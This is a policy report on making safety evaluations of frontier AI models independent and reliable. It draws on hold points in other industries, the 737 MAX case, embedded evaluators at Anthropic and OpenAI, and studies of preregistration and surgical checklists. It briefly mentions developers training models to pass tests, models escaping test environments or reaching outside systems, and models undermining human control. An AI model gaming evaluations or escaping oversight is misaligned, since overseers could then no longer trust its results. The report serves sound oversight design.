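| Internal quality unit | Inspects colleagues' studies and reports to management | Throughout | Yes, unless management intervenes |
| Auditor | Reviews records and practices | Afterwards | Yes |

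At a witness point, the team invites an observer to watch a step but may go ahead if nobody comes. At a hold point, the team must wait until a named person consents, even if that person is busy.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and laboratories

Under the American quality rules for nuclear plants (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50), a plant's owner can choose steps that its representative must inspect or watch, and nobody may go past them without that representative's consent. The work documents must show these hold points so the crew knows about them beforehand. Hold points suit work that will soon be out of reach, such as a weld that a crew is about to bury in concrete. Nobody may inspect their own work. The people responsible for quality may work for the plant's owner, but they need enough independence from cost and schedule to put safety first.

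Aircraft certification relies more on witnesses. Under FAA Order 8110.4C, the agency's manual for approving aircraft designs, engineers approve the test plan and inspectors check that the aircraft matches its design. An FAA employee, or someone the agency has authorised who may work for the manufacturer, then watches the test to confirm that the crew follows the plan. A witness can notice things the written data leave out, such as a pilot repeating a manoeuvre until it works.

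Laboratories that run safety studies for the FDA must have an internal quality unit, and 21 CFR 58.35 requires its staff to be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct the study they inspect. They visit the study at intervals, look for unauthorised deviations and compare the final report with the raw data. They also sign a statement in the report giving the dates of their inspections. If they find a problem that could affect the study's integrity, they must tell the study director and management immediately, but they can't stop the study themselves. The FDA can see the unit's procedures and inspection dates, but the regulation does not give it routine access to the findings, which probably makes it easier for staff to write frankly about their colleagues.

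The separation applies to each study, so a small AI evaluator could copy it without hiring anyone. If it has two projects under way, someone working on one could inspect the other.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to act on its behalf. Boeing had a unit of these employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

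In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about this and did not tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure in their work.

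Boeing also changed MCAS during certification, extending it to low speeds in 2016 and letting it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The agency could refuse approval, but that power was of little use because the people who understood the change did not fully explain it.

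These inquiries did not show that delegation always fails. A separate committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue. Congress kept the system that December, but required the FAA to approve each authorised employee and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with these employees.

An AI developer's own testers have less independence than Boeing's authorised employees did. Those employees had a formal duty to a public agency, and no airline could fly the aircraft until the agency approved it. In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before release, so the developer's testers generally report only to the developer. They may know the model better than any outsider, as Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft. The 737 MAX case suggests that testers should report their findings, and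 every change made since, directly to whoever can refuse a release.

### What outside evaluators ask for

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party organisations that test models. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part.

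SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It must also say in the report if its access was too limited to assess something properly. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and refuses money for other tests, and it discloses the arrangement in either case. It never accepts payment that depends on the result.

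SecureBio has also added protections against developers who might train their models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It reports only summary scores, so that a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed.

SecureBio can change or decline a test if it thinks the protections against harmful use of its materials are inadequate, but this does not let it block the model's release.

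### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. The two companies then had to negotiate terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic disputes that this account describes all of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports.

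In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. It set out a fuller scheme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the scheme's three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. The third adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

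Anthropic placed SecureBio in the first tier, with the task of reviewing what the company's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. The need for approval is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's principle that it controls its own public reports. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

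The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's terms come mostly from its own announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
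| Can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Cannot see | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI's internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Talking to staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Freely only with pre-approved employees; with others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI |
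| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Stopping a test, training run or release | No such power announced | No such power announced |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, but readers may still never learn what the employee said.

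Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but "employee-level" still poorly describes access that excludes most colleagues and their messages.

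Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may be more cautious in interviews.

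### What deep access has produced so far

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They came from a separate project that began before the embedded programme, but they give an idea of what deep access can achieve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

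Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, but the redactions still require readers to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

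The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows the limits of an audit. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement nearly four months after that date. The finding can change how Anthropic assesses its next models, but it came too late to affect the company's July decisions.

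As far as the published terms show, none of these arrangements gives an evaluator the formal power to stop anything. In the older industries' terms, the embedded evaluators are witnesses and auditors. Their influence comes from what they can publish, so the dispute over editorial control concerned the only power they had. This fits the industry's own description of outside testing, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents as a complement to internal assessments, for use where appropriate.

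### The accord, the laws and the levels of assurance

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could keep this pledge by hiring a first-tier evaluator that can't publish without the company's approval.

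Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can test whether a company follows its procedures over time, but it won't stop a particular release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July 2026, so an auditor who came once a year could have found all three already in use.

The EU's Code of Practice applies closer to the release decision. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing them internally. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers little time or poor access may also find no qualified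 evaluator willing to do the work. The developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

"Audited" can therefore mean anything from a few interviews to months of access to internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mostly cover one particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the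 company.

METR's access at Anthropic resembles level 2 more than level 1, though nobody appears to have formally graded it. The levels describe what the auditor could check, and heavy redactions can leave the public able to check much less.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Under this rule, findings about the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have applied automatically to the August version. They also propose a body that would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, though according to the paper, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim.

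### Can the watchers be independent?

Evaluators depend on developers for access, which affects how they work. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their findings and say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgement while drafting.

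That admission is unusually candid, and it probably describes a pressure that every evaluator feels. An evaluator can soften a sentence without being threatened, because both sides know that the developer chooses whom to invite next time. If a law required access and an independent body assigned the evaluators, this pressure would be much weaker.

Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and already had other business with Faculty's owner, Accenture. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in December under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they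 assess. Faculty may still do excellent work, but if Anthropic disliked the results, Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract.

METR is in a stronger position, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Not every evaluator can count on gifts of that size, so an article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. A developer could then no longer punish a critical report by withholding the next payment. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. The developers run the Forum, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

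Watchers also need expertise, and few people have it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its scheme, which gives independent researchers employee-level access, to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind their methods.

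The volume of material supports Krell's point. Six people each reading 50 transcripts a day for eight weeks would get through 12,000. Anthropic's own search for incidents covered about 481 million, roughly 40,000 times as many. Software can do the first pass, but the AI agent in Anthropic's earlier review missed a set of important runs. Evaluators therefore have to sample, and sampling works much better for some faults than for others.

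If an observer makes unannounced visits on two of the ten days of the cyber test, chosen at random, a fault that lasts five days has a 78 per cent chance of being present on at least one visit, while a fault that lasts one day has a 20 per cent chance. Random visits are therefore better for finding bad habits, such as staff regularly changing the harness without approval, than for finding a single serious mistake, which they will probably miss. A team should therefore put fixed hold points where one mistake could do lasting damage.

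Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor who certifies that a model is safe in this respect is therefore giving an opinion. The objection applies less to procedures, because a witness can confirm that the target machines were offline and that the team scored every task by the agreed rule, even if experts disagree about what the scores imply.

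### Two hold points and one witness point

In the ten-day test, the first hold point belongs at the end of day two, before the model runs its first command. It comes before tuning starts on day three because practice tasks can reach a real company's systems as easily as test tasks can. The holder should be a colleague at the evaluator who is outside the testing team, and could be the person who approves protocol changes. The holder reviews the results of the connection attempts and the signed page on internet access that both sides agreed to, then repeats at least one of the attempts. If the page allows internet access, the holder should ask why the test needs it. A hold is justified here because the team can rerun a spoiled task but cannot undo an attack on an outsider. No scores exist yet, so they cannot influence the decision.

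The second hold point comes before release, once the report has arrived on day ten. The developer should not release the model until a named senior person who is not responsible for the launch has read the report and agreed to the safeguards. The evaluator should send the report directly to this person, because at Boeing important findings did not reach the people who needed them. This person also needs a list of every change to the model since the tested checkpoint. The evaluator should be free to publish the date it delivered the report, so that outsiders can see whether the release came first.

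The evaluator could hold the power to block a launch, which would make the decision more independent. But the evaluator has tested only one kind of risk, and this power would give a developer even more reason to choose a lenient evaluator. A regulator would be a better outside body to hold it, if one existed with the authority and expertise.

If the report is late, the protocol can still allow the developer to release the model on time with stronger safeguards in place, because the score is used only to decide whether the model needs them. The developer then gains nothing by giving the evaluator too little time, except in the rare case where it would rather add the safeguards than get the result. The protocol should not allow this release if the evaluator has warned of a separate danger, such as a flaw in the safeguards.

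The scoring on day nine is the witness point. The evaluator invites someone from another organisation to watch, in person or by video, with at least a day's notice. The team may have to decide whether a mistyped flag counts, or whether the model found a shortcut that the protocol didn't foresee, and one decision could move the score from nine to ten. The observer has no vote but can record any disagreement in a separate statement. If nobody comes, the team scores the tasks anyway, because the transcripts remain available for someone else to rescore later.

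The freeze at the end of day four, which stops tuning before the final run, does not need a hold point. Software can block the run if any file has changed, and the team can use spare tasks if someone makes a mistake. A third signature would add little protection, and a holder with many forms to sign is more likely to approve them without checking.

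## Do procedural controls improve testing, and what do they cost?

Hold points, witnesses, run registers and signatures take time from a team that has only ten days. Medicine and psychology adopted similar controls years ago, and researchers in those fields have tried to measure their effects.

### Positive results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered outcomes in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, using the public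 database ClinicalTrials.gov.

Before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as their main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Almost half might therefore have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, which is not far below the earlier 57 per cent.

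The study still cannot show that registration caused the drop, because the switch to registration coincided exactly with the year 2000 and anything else that changed around then could have produced the same pattern. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's added benefit harder to detect, and the funding institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations, such as a move away from placebo comparisons, but they make no causal claim.

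Some psychology journals publish registered reports, for which they review the plan and agree in principle to publish the study before the researchers collect data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44 per cent of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers. The two groups came from different researchers asking different questions, and people may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of reviewing the plan from the effect of promising to publish. In sport science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* found a smaller gap, with 70 per cent for registered reports and 86 per cent for ordinary papers, but it included only ten registered reports.

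Preregistration without such a review has a weaker record. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but did not find them. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. Earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, but those comparisons included registered reports. Reviewing the plan may therefore matter more than registering it in advance, which would favour the UK AI Security Institute's practice of having research directors and outside advisers comment on a draft.

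A drop in positive results is only indirect evidence of better research. In medicine and psychology, it suggests less selective reporting because researchers usually want a positive result. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities usually prefer a low score, so scores might go up if registration reduced bias.

### Plans that reports did not follow

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the changes. In 58 of the 67 trials, the researchers departed from their planned outcomes without declaring it. The reports also contained 365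 new outcomes that the researchers did not identify as new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, which is true, but CONSORT already allows for this. They also argued that the discrepancies they reviewed did not change how the trials should be interpreted. This argument is stronger, because only 23 of the 756 discrepancies concerned a planned main outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether any of them changed a trial's conclusions. But readers can tell which changes are harmless only by comparing the report with the plan, which took one to seven hours per trial.

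The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether registration makes trials better. It does show that a registered plan and an endorsed guideline are not enough if nobody compares the plan with the report. Without registration, the project would have had no plans to compare with the reports. In an AI evaluation, one person could make that comparison in a day. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their own study after planning it and said so in the paper, which is all CONSORT requires for such changes.

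### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the number of sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

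Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each of two three-month periods, one before the checklist was introduced and one after. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a fall of 20 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. A modest benefit is possible, but the near-halving of deaths in the first study is very unlikely for checklists as Ontario introduced them.

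Both studies compared hospitals with their own earlier results and had no control group, so neither can firmly separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes. At one hospital in the first study, staff already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Something other than those steps must explain the fall, such as better teamwork, chance, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied. A step on the checklist is a much more plausible explanation for the improvement at another hospital, where the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent.

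The two studies' results on deaths are also closer than the headline figures suggest. Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the four hospitals in high-income countries, but that fall was not statistically significant either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, reports similarly mixed results.

Haynes and colleagues had a local leader at every hospital, trained the staff and told each site where it was falling short. Ontario did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff there may not have used the checklist properly, although the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. The table compares the reported compliance with figures from studies in which someone recorded what staff did.

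| Rule | Source of the figure | How often people followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Report planned outcomes and declare any changes (67 trials) | Outside researchers | 13% of trials |
| Carry out six basic safety steps (eight pilot hospitals, with the checklist) | Trained data collectors or the surgical team | 57% of patients |
| Complete the whole checklist (one Dutch hospital) | A study of the hospital | 39% of operations |
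| Use the checklist (Ontario, after June 2010) | The hospitals themselves | at least 98% of operations |

These figures measure different things, but other evidence also casts doubt on the last row. Several of the hospital staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* mentioned checklists that someone had marked as complete when they were not. Hospitals in Colorado described the checklist as standard practice. For a quality improvement project, trained team members at ten hospitals there recorded how staff used it, and *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) concluded from the 854 observations that compliance was suboptimal. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public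 Health was similarly sceptical about Ontario.

At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. Surgical teams may well skip items when a patient is close to death, and Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the difference. An AI evaluator could similarly overestimate the benefit of following a protocol by comparing tests that followed it with tests that did not, because the second group would include most of the tests that were already going badly.

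### Evidence from AI testing

Thomas and colleagues came close to testing a procedural control on AI when they checked whether false effects recurred with the next model released, but chance may explain much of what they found, and they studied the use of models to label data rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. Registration has also made some departures easier to identify and judge, because the plans specified what should have happened. Khurdi's registered rules required reruns that never took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor's plan contained halts that they did not enforce. None of this work compares the accuracy of safety evaluations run with and without procedural controls, so the case for using such controls in AI rests mainly on other fields and on calculations of how much bias they could prevent.

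Researchers could test the controls directly by having several teams evaluate the same model with a harness and tasks that contain the same planted faults, such as a missing file, a wrong answer key and an open network connection. Half the teams, chosen at random, would work with an outside approver and a readiness review, and the others would work as they normally do. The researchers could then count the faults each team found and compare its score with the score on a corrected version of the test. The study would need enough teams to average out differences in skill, and the teams would know they were being watched. Surgery also lacked such evidence when Ontario adopted the checklist. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown that it worked, although one was feasible.

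### What the controls cost

Filling in forms leaves engineers less time to find the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, and a dangerous model can look safe if that search is weak. This is a serious objection to procedural controls because outside evaluators often have only about a week with a model.

The time that controls take depends on how many there are. In an invented example, three people have 240 working hours between them in the ten-day test. Six approval requests each take two people half an hour, the readiness review takes two people half a day, and records take one person half a day. That adds up to 18 hours, or 7.5 per cent of the total. If the team made up the time by running 46 tasks instead of 50, the standard error of a 20 per cent score would rise only from 5.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Allowing two optional reruns after high scores, by contrast, nearly doubles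 a borderline model's chance of avoiding stronger safeguards.

Taking the time from tuning would be worse, because nobody can calculate how much of the model's ability the team would then miss. The team should therefore write as much of the plan as it can before it gets access to the model, and let software keep the logs. Introducing a control can also take only modest time and money. The pilot hospitals took between one week and one month to introduce the surgical checklist, and Haynes and colleagues describe the process as neither costly nor lengthy.

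Evaluators can also save time by choosing their tests carefully. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) to start by identifying the decision that the work will inform and the results that would change the next step. Light tests can then show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. However, light tests can also give false reassurance, since a model that solves 20 per cent of tasks on average will fail all of the first ten tasks about 11 per cent of the time. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the International Network's members agree that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.

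Controls can also hinder discovery. A tester who needs a signature for every new prompt will try fewer prompts and may not follow up something odd in a transcript. Teams can avoid most of this by tuning the evaluation freely before a fixed final run, but a team that realises late that its tasks miss an important ability may still leave them unchanged for fear that a change would look suspicious. Readers can make this less likely by judging a declared change by the reasons given for it.

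The Ontario results support another objection, that staff who have to report full compliance may learn to tick the boxes without thinking. A signed form can then make everyone less careful. Checks that produce their own evidence are less prone to this, because an attempt to connect to the internet succeeds or fails regardless of what the person running it expects. Approvals by people are harder to protect, but a manager could occasionally plant an error in a request, such as the wrong checkpoint, to see whether the approver notices. If approvers miss most of the planted errors, the team should redesign or drop that approval.

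Many of these rules come from industries whose products change slowly. A drug laboratory may test the same tablet by the same method for years, so detailed instructions are worth the effort, but an AI team may replace its harness before anyone has reused the instructions. Old rules can also be dangerous, as the UK institute found when it relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models. It helps to write rules that specify results, such as "no machine the model can reach may contact an outside server", rather than instructions for particular software. Rules can also be set to expire with each new model unless someone renews them, though that person still has to understand what the new model can do.

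### Matching the control to the stakes

Procedural controls are most burdensome when a team applies all of them to every change. The nuclear industry uses a "graded approach", which matches the strictness of a control to what is at stake. On the same principle, workers follow some nuclear procedures line by line and need not have others at hand.

An AI team could grade most changes by asking whether the change could affect the score or the decision, and whether the team could undo any harm. A change that cannot affect the result needs only a log entry. If a change could affect the result but the team can rescore or rerun the tasks, a second person should approve it first. Work should stop if there is a risk of harm outside the test, or if the team no longer knows what it is testing.

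The scheme below applies this to the ten-day test. It is an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Day | Log entry only | Second person approves first | Work stops until resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting a spelling mistake in the signed protocol | Changing the threshold or the number of attempts per task | The developer and evaluator disagree about internet access |
| 2 | Restarting a machine that did not start | Replacing a broken task with the next spare | A connection attempt that should fail gets through |
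| 3–4 | Trying a new prompt, tool or setting on practice tasks, within the agreed limits | Extending the time or computing budget for tuning | The model reaches a system outside the test |
| 5–7 | Resending a request that never reached the model | Repairing the harness and choosing which tasks to rerun | The model leaves the test environment, or the developer replaces the checkpoint |
| 8 | Labelling a failed task as a refusal, with no change to its score | Excluding a task or giving it another run | A transcript shows contact with a real organisation |
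| 9 | Adding a note to explain an unchanged score | Accepting a flag with a typing error | Transcripts are missing |
| 10 | Making a sentence in the report clearer | Changing a headline conclusion | The developer discloses a change to the model since the test |

The second person is the approver, who is from outside the testing team and does not see the score. Sometimes the team stops work only temporarily. If the developer replaces the checkpoint on day six, for example, the team pauses while it and the developer decide whether to restart, run a bridging test or finish with the old checkpoint.

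Tuning needs the fewest approvals because the team expects to make changes during it and does not report the practice scores. From day five, changing a prompt would need a second person's approval because it could affect the reported result.

The biggest drawback of this scheme is probably the wait for approval at night. The engineer who finds the harness bug at midnight would have to pause the run and call the approver. In the original example, 15 tasks ran between midnight and nine, so waiting until morning would delay almost a third of the run. An approver who answers within two hours would reduce that to about three tasks. The evaluator would therefore need to keep an approver on call overnight during the final run.

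A graded scheme also depends on someone choosing the right grade. The engineer might honestly regard her midnight repair as a minor bug fix, even though the model did far better afterwards. Once the final run has begun, it is safer for software to automatically send the approver every change to the harness, the final prompts or the scoring code. Someone outside the team can then read a sample of the entries marked as needing no approval. If four of 40 such entries should have gone to the approver, a random sample of ten has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
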